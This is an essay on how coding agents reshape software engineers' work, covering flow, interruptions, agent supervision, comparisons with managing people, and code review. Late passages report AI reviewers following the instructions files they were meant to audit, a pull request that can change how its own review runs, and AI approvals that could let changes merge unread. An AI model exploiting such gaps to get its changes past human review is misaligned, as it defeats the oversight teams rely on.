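# From Writing Code to Supervising AI Coding Agents: How the Software Engineer's Work Changes and What Is Lost

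## What programmers did before coding agents, and what they now hand over

Software engineers design, build and maintain computer programs. For most of the profession's history, they wrote the code themselves. Many now give much of that writing to a coding agent, an AI system that takes an instruction in plain language and carries out a software task in many steps, reading files, editing code and running commands. The engineer describes what the software should do, waits while the agent works, then checks and corrects the result. Supervision means everything a person does to direct, watch, check and correct an agent. Some teams say they now finish in a day what used to take two weeks, but some engineers say they have lost the part of the work they liked best and worry that they no longer understand the programs they are responsible for.

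Writing code was only part of a programmer's job. Before agents, the day usually began with someone else's request, and much of it was spent working out what that person wanted. The programmer then found the part of the program that the request affected, chose an approach, wrote the code, ran it, and debugged it, which means finding out why it did the wrong thing. In between, programmers tested their work, read colleagues' code and answered questions. In larger companies, several people handled a request before it reached the programmer. LangChain's *How Coding Agents Are Reshaping Engineering, Product and Design*, a post by a company that makes tools for building agents, describes how someone usually wrote a requirements document, designers turned it into a picture of the finished screen, and engineers turned the picture into working software.

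Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, estimates that building the software is about a third of the job, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI and the ‘skinny hamburger, fat bun’ problem*. This is a round number from a conference talk, and Lichtenberg gives no time measurements to support it, so it is weak evidence. It also seems slightly at odds with the view of Alenezi (2026), in *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems*, that the established ways of organising software projects all treat writing code as the central activity and the one that sets the pace. But they can both be true, because a step can delay the rest of a project without taking up most of anyone's time.

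### One small change, by hand

Suppose customers of an online bookshop keep complaining that its search page is full of books they can't buy. A colleague in customer support asks for an "in stock only" checkbox to filter the results.

The programmer first has to find out what that means, and asks whether a book on back order counts as in stock. The colleague hadn't thought about it, and decides that it doesn't. The programmer then has to decide where the filter should go. Part of the search page runs in the customer's browser, and part runs on the shop's computers, where it queries the database. Filtering in the browser would be quicker to write, but the shop sends results twenty at a time, so a page of twenty books might shrink to three. So the filter should go in the database query.

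Now the programmer writes a tick box, a line that passes its state along, and a new condition in the query. The first attempt has a fault. A customer who has reached page five of the results and then ticks the box sees an empty page, because the shorter list has only two pages. The programmer finds the cause and changes the code so that ticking the box returns the customer to page one. Writing, running and fixing code is the part of the day that can bring flow, which is full absorption in a task.

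Before showing the work to anyone, the programmer adds automated tests, programs that run the software and check whether it behaves as specified. One test creates three books, marks one as sold out, searches with the box ticked and checks that two results come back.

Then the programmer opens a pull request, a proposed change that must be checked before anyone merges it into the shared code. Colleagues see the change as a diff, which shows exactly which lines it adds and removes. Opening the pull request also starts continuous integration, a system that runs the automated tests on every proposed change and can block the merge if they fail. The tests pass, and the change goes to code review, in which someone other than the author reads it before the merge. The reviewer remembers that the shop sells e-books, which have no stock count, and sees that the new filter hides every one of them. The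 programmer corrects the condition and adds a test for e-books, the reviewer approves, and the programmer merges. The code took an hour or two to write, but the whole task could easily have taken two days, most of it spent waiting for people to answer.

### The same change through an agent

With an agent, the programmer starts by writing a paragraph that tells it to add an "in stock only" box to the search page, treat back-ordered books as out of stock, leave the other filters alone and add tests. The agent then loops through reading the relevant files, planning the change, editing the code, running the tests and checking the output.

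A coding agent is built around a large language model, which can only produce text. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, define coding agents as tools that use such models and can call other tools. When the model produces a request to open a file, the program around it opens the file and adds the contents to the text the model works from. The model then produces its next request, perhaps to make an edit or run the tests. If a test fails, the program adds the error message to the text, and the model's next edit responds to it. In the bookshop example, the agent might find and fix the empty page this way before the programmer hears of it.

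How well the loop runs seems to depend a good deal on what the developer gives the agent. In Every's *Compound engineering gets an upgrade*, a developer reports that with a good plan and the right background information, the agent usually gets the work right, and calls this phase boring, in the best way. In *GenAI-based development platform* (2026), another developer reports that an agent given a whole plan, down to the final steps of saving and uploading the change, would stop partway through. The developer fixed this by writing ordinary code to run the fixed sequence of steps and keeping the language model for the parts that need it.

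An agent may also stop on purpose. Wu and colleagues describe a typical case in which the agent, midway through a task, asks for permission to run a command and the developer must approve or refuse. This action approval differs from reviewing the agent's code because a command can delete data, and opening a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the diff.

Otherwise the programmer waits. The agent wait, the time between giving an agent a task and getting the result, often lasts minutes and is hard to predict. The programmer then reads the diff and tries out the page. Wu and colleagues found that developers step in when an agent has misunderstood the task, picked an unsuitable approach or changed more than they asked for, and any of these could happen with the filter. After that, the change goes through a pull request, continuous integration and a colleague's review, as it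 did before agents.

The programmer has handed over the writing and most of the debugging, along with some decisions, which are easier to overlook. A programmer writing the query by hand runs into the question about back orders even if nobody has raised it, because the condition has to handle them one way or the other. With an agent, the programmer must think of the question beforehand or spot the answer in the diff afterwards. The choice between the browser and the database may never come up. If nobody mentions e-books, the agent may well hide them and deliver passing tests that don't cover them.

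Coding assistants, which came before agents, left these decisions to the programmer. An assistant suggests code or answers questions while a person writes. The programmer types the first half of the stock condition, the assistant offers the second half, and the programmer accepts it or keeps typing. Even these small suggestions took time to check. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which programmers using the assistant Copilot spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions. But the programmer was still working in the file and judging only a line or two at a time. With an agent, the programmer may have to understand changes across many files, monitor the agent's steps and answer its requests.

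Programmers have long divided their work into two loops, an inner one of writing, testing and debugging and an outer one of reviewing, releasing and watching the software in use. In *Own the Outer Loop*, agents run the inner loop and engineers keep the outer one. *Fragments* (2026), a post on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, quotes a thesis that proposes a middle loop for directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. The thesis found that work had moved from creating to verifying, though not the kind of verifying that reviewers and testers had known. The bookshop example fits the middle loop better. Reading the agent's diff and sending it back isn't writing code, and it isn't code review in the old sense either, since no colleague has seen the change yet.

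### How far the shift has gone

AI tools spread through programming before agents did. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys its users every year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. In 2025, 31% of respondents used agents at work. By late April 2026, the figure was 59% in a smaller survey of 1,100 people reported in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), and daily use had risen from 14% to 37%.

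JetBrains (2026), a company that sells programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. The comparable weekly figure in Stack Overflow's April survey was 50%. The students and executives in Stack Overflow's sample seem to explain little of the gap, since the figure is still only 51% among full-stack developers, who build both the visible and the hidden parts of an application. The wording of the questions may explain more. Stack Overflow offered a separate answer for AI tools that are "not autonomous", while JetBrains counted agents "in one form or another", and many products now fall between non-autonomous tools and agents. Stack Overflow's sample is also not random, since respondents choose to take part and mostly hear of the survey through the site, according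 to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026).

Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), published in October, reports the newest annual results, drawn from more than 30,000 people. Among those who use AI, 66% use coding agents. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 59% from April, which was a share of all respondents. About a third of daily AI users spend four or more hours a day with it. *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills* (Salivio, 2026) reports a European job board's survey in which 94% of respondents said their workplace already uses AI tools. The survey also found that developers now write a smaller share of their code directly.

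At least half of working programmers seem to have been using an agent every week by the middle of 2026, and quite possibly nearly all were. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run on their own, and most worked with one agent at a time.

### Deciding, executing, delivering

People disagree about what work will be left to humans once agents write the code. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides software work into three layers: deciding, executing and delivering. In Wladawsky-Berger's (2026) list, deciding covers framing the problem, specifying requirements, setting priorities and planning; executing covers designing and implementing the code; and delivering covers testing, verification, integration, release and maintenance. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI compresses the executing layer, while deciding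 and delivering are hard to automate and more capable models alone will not change that. Narayanan adds that these two layers are arguably growing, because when building takes less effort, it is easy to start projects and hard to keep up with deciding on them and verifying them.

Yahoo Finance seems to be an example of this. Its product chief, George Leimer, told Lichtenberg that two-week work cycles now take a day, and that the team once received feedback at 4:45 on a Friday afternoon and had a fix reviewed and released by 8:30 that evening. He also said the major bottleneck is delivery, when the work already looks finished but reviews and security risks remain. Leimer is a manager describing his own team, but his complaint about delivery gives the account some credibility.

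Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence concerns jobs. In the first full year after New York State added a box for AI to its mass-layoff notices, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked it. That counts against the idea that agents have made engineers redundant, but it is little help in determining which layer the remaining engineers work in. The layers are also already starting to overlap. The bookshop's agent, for example, wrote and ran tests, which belong to delivery.

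Laurie Voss, who co-founded npm, a service for sharing JavaScript code, expects agents to take over far more of programmers' work. In *We are all Product Engineers now*, Voss (2026) sorts that work by how soon this will happen. The cost of writing code has already collapsed. Agents will soon take over reviewing and maintaining code, followed by releasing software and scaling it up for more users. Only three tasks are "possibly safe": deciding what to build, defining what counts as good, and making the result a pleasure to use. Voss grants that agents are mediocre at everything that comes after writing code, but sees no structural reason for them to stay that way. On tests that ask agents to fix bugs from real projects, the best models went from roughly 50% to roughly 95% in two years, and they now score around 59% on harder versions.

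Those scores show that agents are getting better at fixing bugs. Voss openly assumes that agents will go on to take over review and operations, and tells readers who reject that assumption to stop reading. Both sides agree that people will keep deciding what to build, but they disagree about delivery. If checking a change and keeping it running are skills, better models should acquire them, and the engineer's current supervising role is temporary. But Narayanan also counts answering for the software when it fails as part of delivery, and if somebody has to do that, better models won't remove the need for that person. Current practice can't settle the disagreement. In Stack Overflow's October results, 67% of developers who use AI had it generate code in areas they knew well and 61% used it for debugging, but only 20% used it to release, run or troubleshoot software that customers depend on.

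## Why writing code brings deep focus and supervising agents may break it

When programmers have an agent write their code, they give up the part of the day that could bring flow. In *If We Are So Rich, Why Aren't We Happy?*, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi draws on more than 10,000 interviews from around the world to describe flow as an experience so engrossing and enjoyable that it is worth having for its own sake. People typically find it in music, sports and games, but they also find it at work. *Finding Flow* reports that adults experience flow more often on the job than in their free time, even though they are less happy and less motivated than average while working. Csikszentmihalyi thinks work brings more flow because a job, like a game, usually has clear goals, rules and feedback.

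Flow needs a clear goal, immediate feedback and a challenge that matches the person's skill. In *The Conditions of Flow*, Csikszentmihalyi explains this match through the example of Alex, a boy learning tennis. At first, getting the ball over the net is hard enough to hold his attention. With practice it becomes boring, and playing a much better opponent makes him anxious. He needs a harder challenge when he is bored and more skill when he is anxious. The match depends on how hard the challenge seems to him and how skilled he thinks he is. When all three conditions hold, people focus entirely on the task, their worries fade, and hours can pass unnoticed.

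Psychologists still disagree about how to measure flow. Some count the goals, feedback and challenge as parts of it, while others treat them as its causes. They also disagree about whether flow has to be enjoyable. Two studies that both report "flow" may therefore have measured different things.

### The conditions of flow, with and without an agent

Writing code meets these conditions unusually well. The programmer adding the "in stock only" filter to the bookshop has a goal for the afternoon and a much smaller one at any given minute, such as making the query skip sold-out books or finding out why page five is empty. Reaching one small goal usually reveals the next. In *Theory of Developer Momentum* (Starr, Mann and Storey, 2026), a developer says that absorption feels like "always chasing the next thing" and never comes when the reason for the last step is unclear.

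Writing code by hand also gives quick feedback. In *Edit-Run Behavior in Programming and Debugging* (2021), developers' cycles of editing and running code lasted three minutes on average, and in 60% of those cycles they edited only one file. Programmers can't tell whether they have understood a program until they run it, so delays hurt. One developer interviewed by Starr and colleagues said that waits of five or ten minutes for test results were the worst, because they were too short to do anything else but long enough to be a nuisance. Many waits for agents are about as long.

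Programmers can also adjust the challenge somewhat, by saving a hard problem for the morning or picking an easier one on a day when colleagues keep asking questions. They describe being absorbed in the work much as Csikszentmihalyi does. One said that in flow the brain goes quiet except for the problem, and time disappears.

With an agent, the overall goal is as clear as before, and perhaps clearer, since the developer has had to write it down. But the agent now handles the small goals. The developer gets back a diff and has to decide whether it is right, with no obvious place to start or stop. In the survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 57% said that dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete was very or extremely demanding. The developer now acts mostly by giving instructions, and gets feedback on them only when the run ends. The level of challenge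 also varies widely. Waiting takes no skill, but reviewing a large diff in unfamiliar code may be more than the developer can easily manage, so a developer could go quickly from Alex's boredom to Alex's anxiety. In the same survey, 59% found understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written very or extremely demanding, and 58% said the same of keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents.

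Yet 72% of these developers said agents made coding more enjoyable, and 83% said agents reduced their workload. Half of all respondents reported a lighter workload but also rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. These results count against the idea that losing flow makes the work miserable. They don't show that developers still experience flow, because Wu and colleagues asked about enjoyment, which people can have without being absorbed.

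In *EditFlow*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often AI suggestions break a programmer's flow from one edit to the next. They counted a suggestion as keeping the flow if a developer who had just finished one edit would naturally think of the suggested edit next. In one open-source project, a change took eight edits in four files. After the programmer added a new argument to a function call, the natural next step was to change the function itself, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, skipped ahead to a later edit. Cursor, a rival product, suggested undoing an edit the programmer had just finished. Across 50 real changes, 68.81% of the two tools' suggestions broke the flow. Only 8.83% were correct but badly timed, so most of the others were presumably wrong. When 32 developers used a filter that removed flow-breaking suggestions, they finished their tasks about 25%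 faster.

That measures the order of edits, not whether anyone was absorbed. It also concerns suggestions that appear while a person is editing. When an agent carries out the whole task, the programmer no longer has a chain of steps for it to break.

### The cost of picking up the thread

To fix the bookshop's filter, the programmer has to keep in mind what the query returns, how the page numbers depend on it, which test just failed and what to try next. *Task Interruptions in Requirements Engineering* (2017) calls the information a person needs to carry out a task a "problem state", and explains that people can use it for only one task at a time. If the programmer turns to another task that needs its own problem state, they have to rebuild the old one afterwards, which takes longer after a longer pause. A developer in the interviews by Starr and colleagues compared what they hold in mind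 to a castle in the head that an interruption pulls down. Interruptions do the most harm while the developer is still working out what kind of change to make, and may do hardly any once that is clear.

In *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2018), developers agreed in 97% of 141 responses that they need extra time to regain focus after a disruptive interruption. One wrote that an interruption "usually resets my cache". But because the question was about *disruptive* interruptions, its wording already implied some of the harm it was meant to find.

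Recordings of people at work are better evidence. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed two sets of recordings from 2005, covering about 10,000 sessions by 85 programmers. They counted a new session whenever a programmer returned after at least 15 minutes of inactivity in the editor. Programmers made their first edit within a minute in only 10% of sessions, and took more than half an hour in about 30%. They usually looked around the code first, visiting an average of seven places in one of the two sets. When they resumed in the block of code they had last edited, they started within a minute 35% of the time.

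Not all of this delay is due to interruptions. Parnin and Rugaber didn't know what had caused any of the breaks, and they suspected that programmers with the longest delays were debugging, which can take a lot of reading before the first edit. *Programmer Interrupted*, a later summary that seems to draw on the same recordings, states that a programmer takes 10 to 15 minutes to start editing after an interruption. That is a reasonable rough estimate, but the recordings don't support such a definite claim.

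In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged the computers of 27 people in their organisation for two weeks, including developers, researchers and managers, and could see what had caused each interruption. When people responded to an email alert immediately, they spent on average nearly 10 minutes on the email and whatever followed it, then another 16 and a half minutes getting fully back to the suspended work. After an instant message, getting back took 11 minutes. Return times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27 minutes for email, so a few very long absences must have pulled up the average, and a typical return was probably quicker. People got back sooner when the window they had left was still visible.

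Nobody in these studies was waiting for an agent. An agent's return is in some ways less disruptive than an email, because the developer expects it, it concerns their own task, and they chose when to hand the task over, probably at the end of a step. Parnin and Rugaber cite research showing that people resume more easily after finishing a subtask because they have less to remember. But unlike an email, an agent run changes the code, so the developer's understanding of it is out of date even if they remember perfectly how they left it. How much they have to relearn depends on how the run went. One developer told Starr and colleagues that a question from an agent that is still on the right path is easy to pick up, but that when an agent has gone wrong, the developer has to find out how.

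Notes may help developers resume an interrupted task. *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (DeLine and Parnin, 2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they rely heavily on notes for this. Ten of the 12 developers interviewed by Starr and colleagues did the same, and one compared writing notes to writing a prompt for oneself. A developer who has written a careful instruction for an agent already has such a note.

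### How often agents come back

Suppose a developer runs *n* agents, each run lasts *T* minutes, and the developer restarts every agent as soon as it finishes. On average, an agent then finishes every *T*/*n* minutes. With three agents on 15-minute runs, that is every five minutes. These numbers are illustrative, although one interviewed developer did describe waits of 15 minutes.

The developer gets less than five uninterrupted minutes at a time, because each result also takes time to handle. If reading a diff and writing the next instruction takes four minutes, an agent's 15-minute run becomes a 19-minute cycle, and the developer spends 12 of those minutes handling results from three agents. The other seven are split into three stretches of a little over two minutes each, which is shorter than one cycle of editing and running code by hand. With five agents, handling the results would take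 20 minutes, longer than the 19-minute cycle, so agents would start waiting for the developer.

One developer interviewed by Starr and colleagues estimated that it takes about 20 minutes to become absorbed on a fresh morning. This is one person's estimate, but it is of the same order as the times in the recordings. Real runs vary in length, so some gaps will be longer than average. If agents came back at random, once every five minutes on average, the chance that a gap would last at least 20 minutes is *e*⁻⁴, or about 2%. A gap that long would occur once or twice in an eight-hour day, and the developer would only just have become absorbed when it ended. Even a single agent on 15-minute runs comes back too soon, and most developers in Stack Overflow's April survey worked with one agent at a time. Requests to approve actions would shorten the gaps further.

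However, the developer doesn't have to answer at once. A finished agent can sit idle for an hour, and only the agent's time is lost. The developer needs to return every *T*/*n* minutes only to keep every agent busy.

Agents could also be designed to account for the developer's attention. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) proposes that an agent should estimate how useful a message would be, subtract the disruption it would cause the developer at that moment, and stay silent if the result is too low. The paper compares five widely used products and finds nothing in their public documentation to show that any of them estimates this disruption, so for now developers have to judge for themselves which messages deserve their attention.

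### Progress without absorption

Starr and Storey are at the University of Victoria in Canada, and Mann works for Harness, a company that sells software delivery tools. In 2025 they interviewed 12 developers with 10 to 35 years of experience, and in 2026 they interviewed eight of them again, many of whom were by then working with agents. From these interviews they built a theory of momentum, the developer's experience of progress towards the goal of a task. They distinguish momentum from flow, which they treat as absorption, and from motivation, the energy to do the task at all. The distinction is useful because a developer who is debugging can be completely absorbed in hunting down a fault, and frustrated, while making no progress.

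Supervising agents seems to reduce deep focus while increasing the sense of progress. One participant wrote that writing code used to bring on a deep, almost meditative state. This happens much less now that the developer moves between several agents, reviewing and redirecting them, yet the sense of forward motion is stronger: "Flow can decrease while momentum increases."

The theory may also explain why supervising can be tiring even when it takes less effort. Developers compared a task to a hill. On the way up, they don't yet know how to reach the goal, and some feel anxious and doubt themselves. At the top the way becomes clear, and the descent is easy and often elating. Agents shorten the descent by writing the code quickly once the developer knows what is needed. One participant wondered whether this explained a new fatigue, since the next climb begins straight away.

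Other participants were less happy with the trade. One no longer reached flow when working with agents, and another said the loss was widespread on their team. Surveys have also found declines in deep focus. But Starr and colleagues chose these 12 people because they had talked about flow and sustaining development work in earlier interviews, so they may well care about these things more than most. Starr's software product includes measures of momentum, and the later interviews asked people how well the theory's diagrams fitted their experience, which invites agreement. The interviews are good evidence that flow and progress can occur separately, but poor evidence of how often they do.

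Feeling momentum also doesn't guarantee progress. One participant described teams that rush ahead without feedback and feel fast until nobody knows how to change anything. Another said that one developer using agents can move faster than the team can check the results.

### Whether absorption could come back

Developers might become absorbed in design and planning instead. Csikszentmihalyi held that almost any activity can produce flow under the right conditions. Starr and colleagues cite research by Brown and colleagues, who combined activity logs with diaries and found developers in flow while answering email, drafting design documents and reading documentation. Supervising agents also involves more planning. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and Lee (2026) found from Reddit discussions that developers cope with the demands of supervision partly by concentrating on planning. One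 of the most satisfying tasks in the interviews by Starr and colleagues was largely design, in which a developer split an interface that served three purposes into three separate ones.

This seems right but incomplete, because planning is the hard part of the task, where interruptions do the most damage. A developer can probably get absorbed in planning before starting any agents, but probably not while three of them keep interrupting. Planning also gives slower feedback than coding. One developer advised continuing to code when a design is fuzzy, because coding reveals the design's mistakes. An agent can speed up this feedback by building a rough version in a few minutes, and some people report flow in vibe coding, where they build software by talking with an AI and pay little or no attention to the code.

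Longer runs could help more. If agents worked reliably for three hours at a time, a developer running three of them would have one come back every hour on average, leaving time to become absorbed in something else. We can't learn much about this from a controlled experiment on short agent waits, because a three-hour wait is long enough for a different kind of work. The developer would keep that free time only if the agents didn't stop halfway to ask a question and the developer didn't add more of them. A developer who could keep up with 36 agents on three-hour runs would again have one come back every five minutes on average. The developer would also be absorbed in a different task from the agent's, and after three hours away would have more to rebuild and probably a larger diff to understand. Longer runs are still the most promising of the possibilities, because the time between interruptions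 increases when the run length *T* grows faster than the number of agents *n*.

Much hand coding was tedious. One developer in the interviews called fixing a batch of unrelated broken tests "grunt work", and by Csikszentmihalyi's account such work is too easy to bring flow. Programmers also worked mostly in short sessions. In the 2005 recordings, a typical day held several sessions of 15 or 30 minutes, one or two of an hour and about one of two hours, while a four-hour session happened at most once a day. The people Iqbal and Horvitz logged received about four email alerts and three instant-message alerts an hour. So agents threaten perhaps an hour or two of absorption on a good day, and programmers' days were already divided, though less so than a manager's.

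One developer in the interviews no longer reached flow when working with agents, and suspected that the waits and repeated re-orientation were to blame. This developer rarely worked on simple or moderate problems, and tried to automate them away when they came up, so agents had little tedium to remove. The case is close to a test of whether tedium alone explains how agents affect flow. If it did, agents should increase flow by taking the dull work and leaving the hard problems to people.

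## How supervising an agent compares with managing an engineer

Engineering managers gave up most of their coding time long before agents existed. They describe work to someone else, wait for it, check it and answer for it if it goes wrong. If supervising an agent is the same job, software companies already know a good deal about how to do it and how engineers adjust to it.

### What carries over

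*Your AI coding agents need a manager* (Osmani, 2026) makes the fullest case that supervising an agent is like managing an engineer. Osmani, an engineer who writes books on programming with AI, runs four or five agents in the background and another three to five sessions that need closer attention. The skills that help most are a manager's: writing a clear brief, choosing what to delegate, checking work early and following progress through written updates. A good brief gives the outcome, the part of the code where the work belongs, the constraints, what to leave out, and how to tell when the work is finished. Agents that edit the same files get in each other's way much as five engineers would, and the solution in both cases is to divide the work better. Osmani also suggests telling an agent to stop and report what is blocking it after 15 minutes without real progress, and limiting the number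 of agents at work so that reviews don't pile up.

The founder of the RavenDB database learned to delegate coding by managing people. In *15+ years of working with coding agents*, the founder recalls losing track of individual lines of code when the company had between five and ten full-time developers. Features came back written differently from how the founder would have written them, and jobs that felt like two hours' work took days. This was frustrating for a long time. Then several teams finished at about the same time, and the founder saw that together they had built far more than one person could have. The founder now compares working with Claude to working with "a junior developer who is also a savant", and suspects that many developers struggle with agents because they have never managed anyone.

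Olson (2026), drawing on years in engineering management, finds in *Managing AI Like You Manage People* that skills transfer well in both directions between managing people and managing AI. Sensible managers don't expect a new engineer to get everything right the first time. *ICs Using AI Agents Should Think Like Managers*, written by a people manager for engineers who manage nobody, points out that human developers, like agents, misread requirements, drift from the plan and deliver things that work but don't solve the problem.

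All four are describing their own success with skills they already had. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) tested the idea on 249 people. Each person led teams of three human followers through six puzzles and teams of AI agents through six more. Every team member held clues that the others lacked, so the leader had to ask for them. People who led humans well also led agents well, with a correlation of 0.81 after a correction for measurement noise and 0.67 without it. Part of this was skill at puzzles, but the corrected correlation was still 0.69 after Weidmann and colleagues adjusted for such skills. Good leaders asked more questions in both kinds of team. A leader's positive emotion was correlated with success only in the human teams.

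This is good evidence that one managerial skill, getting information out of a team, carries over to agents. It is weaker evidence about coding, because the followers only had to share what they knew, and no leader had to judge whether a piece of work was sound.

### What managers gave up, and what they got for it

*Maker's Schedule, Manager's Schedule* (Graham, 2009) describes two ways of dividing a day. Managers divide theirs into hours and by default change task every hour. Programmers and writers prefer units of at least half a day, because an hour is barely enough to get started. A one-hour meeting takes up an hour of a manager's day, but it can ruin a programmer's whole afternoon by splitting it into two pieces, each too short for anything hard. A programmer who knows the afternoon will be broken up is also a little less likely to start something ambitious in the morning.

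Agents put programmers on something like a manager's schedule, with slots of minutes instead of hours. Graham kept business and meetings from interrupting his other work. In the 1990s he programmed from dinner until about three in the morning and did business in the afternoon, and later he held all his meetings with company founders at the end of the working day. A developer could do the same with agents by letting finished work pile up and reading it all before lunch.

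Managers got something in return for the afternoons they lost. In *The Engineer/Manager Pendulum Goes Mainstream*, Majors, an engineer who co-founded a company, lists the common assumptions that management is always a promotion, pays much more, carries more prestige than engineering and is the only way to have influence. Majors thinks none of these is a good thing. The list also includes the assumption that becoming a manager is a one-way trip. The pendulum in the title is the alternative, a career that alternates between engineering and management.

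An engineer who starts supervising agents usually keeps the same title, and the change itself brings no raise. They may gain some authority over design, since they now direct more work than they could do alone, but probably no more say in what the company builds. They also may not have chosen the change. *Coding with AI Agents is Now a Baseline Expectation for Managers* (2026), by a vice president of engineering at Microsoft, describes putting AI first as the default in many organisations, including the author's own. A manager who misses coding can return to it, but that is harder for an engineer whose old job has itself turned into supervision.

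*Is coordinating a fleet of AI agents the same as managing a team of people?*, written by someone who has led engineering teams for about 15 years, argues that the hardest parts of managing people are the long-term ones, such as careers, motivation, trust and the moral weight of having power over someone's livelihood. None of these applies to agents. That spares the supervisor some difficult work, but it also removes much of what makes management worthwhile, including the chance to watch people grow. A junior engineer who gets good advice may be leading a team in five years and will remember who gave it.

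The supervisor does get output. The RavenDB founder loves the short feedback cycle and says the agent does work that would otherwise not have been done. The vice president joined a team of seven expecting to make two or three pull requests, made 89 in five weeks, and never wants to write code by hand again. But both had already moved into oversight when they took up agents, so they regained some of the building they had lost as managers. An engineer who was still coding every day gives up some of that building to take on oversight. This may partly explain why the people who say the new work feels natural are so often managers.

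### How an agent differs from an engineer

A manager who explains the shop's rules about e-books to an engineer expects to do it once, or perhaps twice. A coding agent has no lasting memory of its own, so it starts each session with only its instructions, the code and any notes people have kept for it, often in a file called AGENTS.md. *Working with AI agents*, documentation from Tessl, which sells tools for agents, advises developers who make the same review comment twice to write it down in such a file. Unlike an engineer's memory, the file can be read by every agent on the project and remains when people leave the company.

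But somebody has to keep the file correct, and no automated test can check whether it is. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reports that three leading agents found only 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns that people had raised about such files. In several cases the reviewing agent loaded the file as its own instructions and followed the rules it was supposed to audit. GitHub's documentation for Copilot's code reviewer shows how this can happen. The reviewer reads its instructions from the version of the project that contains the proposed changes, so a pull request that changes the instructions also changes how it is reviewed. The reviewer also doesn't see people's replies to its comments, and may repeat a comment that they have already resolved or voted down.

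It is hard to make an agent accountable through written instructions. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, recalls depending on other teams' software as an engineering manager. If another team supplied a service for resizing images, Willison read the documentation, resized some images and looked at the code only if something broke. Willison now treats agents the same way for routine work, even in software that other people rely on, and feels guilty about it. A human team damages its reputation if it ships bad software, but Claude Code has no reputation to protect, so Willison's trust depends entirely on how well it has done so far. Each time unchecked code turns out to be right, it becomes easier to skip the next check, even if that check would have found a problem.

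*Own the Outer Loop* argues that a person must be able to account for an agent's changes, including why they are thought to be safe and what would happen if they were wrong. On a human team, the engineer who made a change can do this, and the manager answers for the team's work as a whole. An agent's supervisor has to account for each change as well as answer for the work as a whole.

Engineers also question what they are asked to build. The bookshop's programmer asked whether a book on back order counts as in stock, and an engineer who thinks a feature is a bad idea may say so unprompted. Agents are less reliable at this. *ICs Using AI Agents Should Think Like Managers* lists failing to challenge inconsistent requirements among their typical mistakes. Some leaders in the puzzle experiment similarly said that strong human followers were better at filtering information and occasionally suggested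 a better way to tackle the puzzle. A supervisor can tell an agent to ask when it is unsure, but *AI Manager Styles*, a post about ways of supervising agents, notes that a person who waits for agents to ask is also relying on them to judge when to ask.

Managers learn what each engineer is good at, and a person's abilities tend to go together. Someone who writes an elegant database query almost certainly knows that e-books don't sit on shelves. You can't assume the same of an agent. Tessl calls agents "capable (but spiky)", and the RavenDB founder says that their ignorance will surprise you. Experience helps somewhat. Willison, for example, is confident that Claude Code will get a simple database endpoint right. But some old signs of quality are no longer reliable. A hundred commits, good documentation and thorough tests used to show that somebody had taken care over a project. Willison can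 now produce a project with all of these in half an hour, and he can't tell by looking whether it is any good.

Agents also write code much faster than engineers. Willison points out that software companies organised their whole process around engineers who produce a few hundred lines a day, and asks what else breaks when one engineer produces 2,000. In the vice president's experiment, Copilot made each change, another AI reviewed it, and Copilot revised it until the automated tests passed. The vice president looked at the code only after that, but human attention still quickly became the bottleneck. Two upgrades broke features in ways the tests missed, and the team wondered whether its developers would end up as full-time reviewers. Speed also helps with checking. The RavenDB founder used to review a developer's code days after discussing the feature, but the agent delivers while the founder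 still has the whole problem in mind.

These differences affect how closely a supervisor has to check the code. A manager seldom reads every line of an engineer's code, because the engineer understands the change and a colleague reviews it. When an agent writes the code, nobody understands the change until somebody reads it. That is a reason to compare the supervisor to someone who stays much closer to the code than a manager does. The 15-year team leader likens the supervisor to a principal engineer, a senior engineer who sets direction for people who report to someone else. Tessl suggests a tech lead, who is responsible for all of a project's code without having written every line.

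*AI Manager Styles* describes five degrees of checking. A supervisor can approve every action, review each finished task against a written specification, coordinate several agents at once, let an agent work overnight until the tests pass, or be on call. It recommends moving between them according to the risk, and going back to approving every action for security-sensitive code. This is sensible, but in the overnight style tests replace the supervisor's review, so its safety depends on how good the tests are.

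### What code review is for

Many teams require someone other than the author to approve a change before it is merged. An author rereading their own code knows what it is supposed to do, and easily sees that instead of what it does. A colleague has to work out what the code does by reading it, and brings different knowledge, which is how the bookshop's reviewer thought of e-books. Separating the author from the approver also prevents one person from merging a harmful change alone.

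When an agent writes the code, it isn't obvious who the author is. If the team treats the agent as the author, the engineer who wrote the prompt can approve the result, and the change passes review with only one person having looked at it. That engineer reads the code with fresher eyes than someone who had typed it, but will probably miss any case, such as e-books, that they forgot when writing the prompt.

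GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that where a project requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the change doesn't count, so another reviewer has to approve it. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let an AI reviewer's approval count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. In a project that requires one approval, turning it on could let a change through without any colleague having read it.

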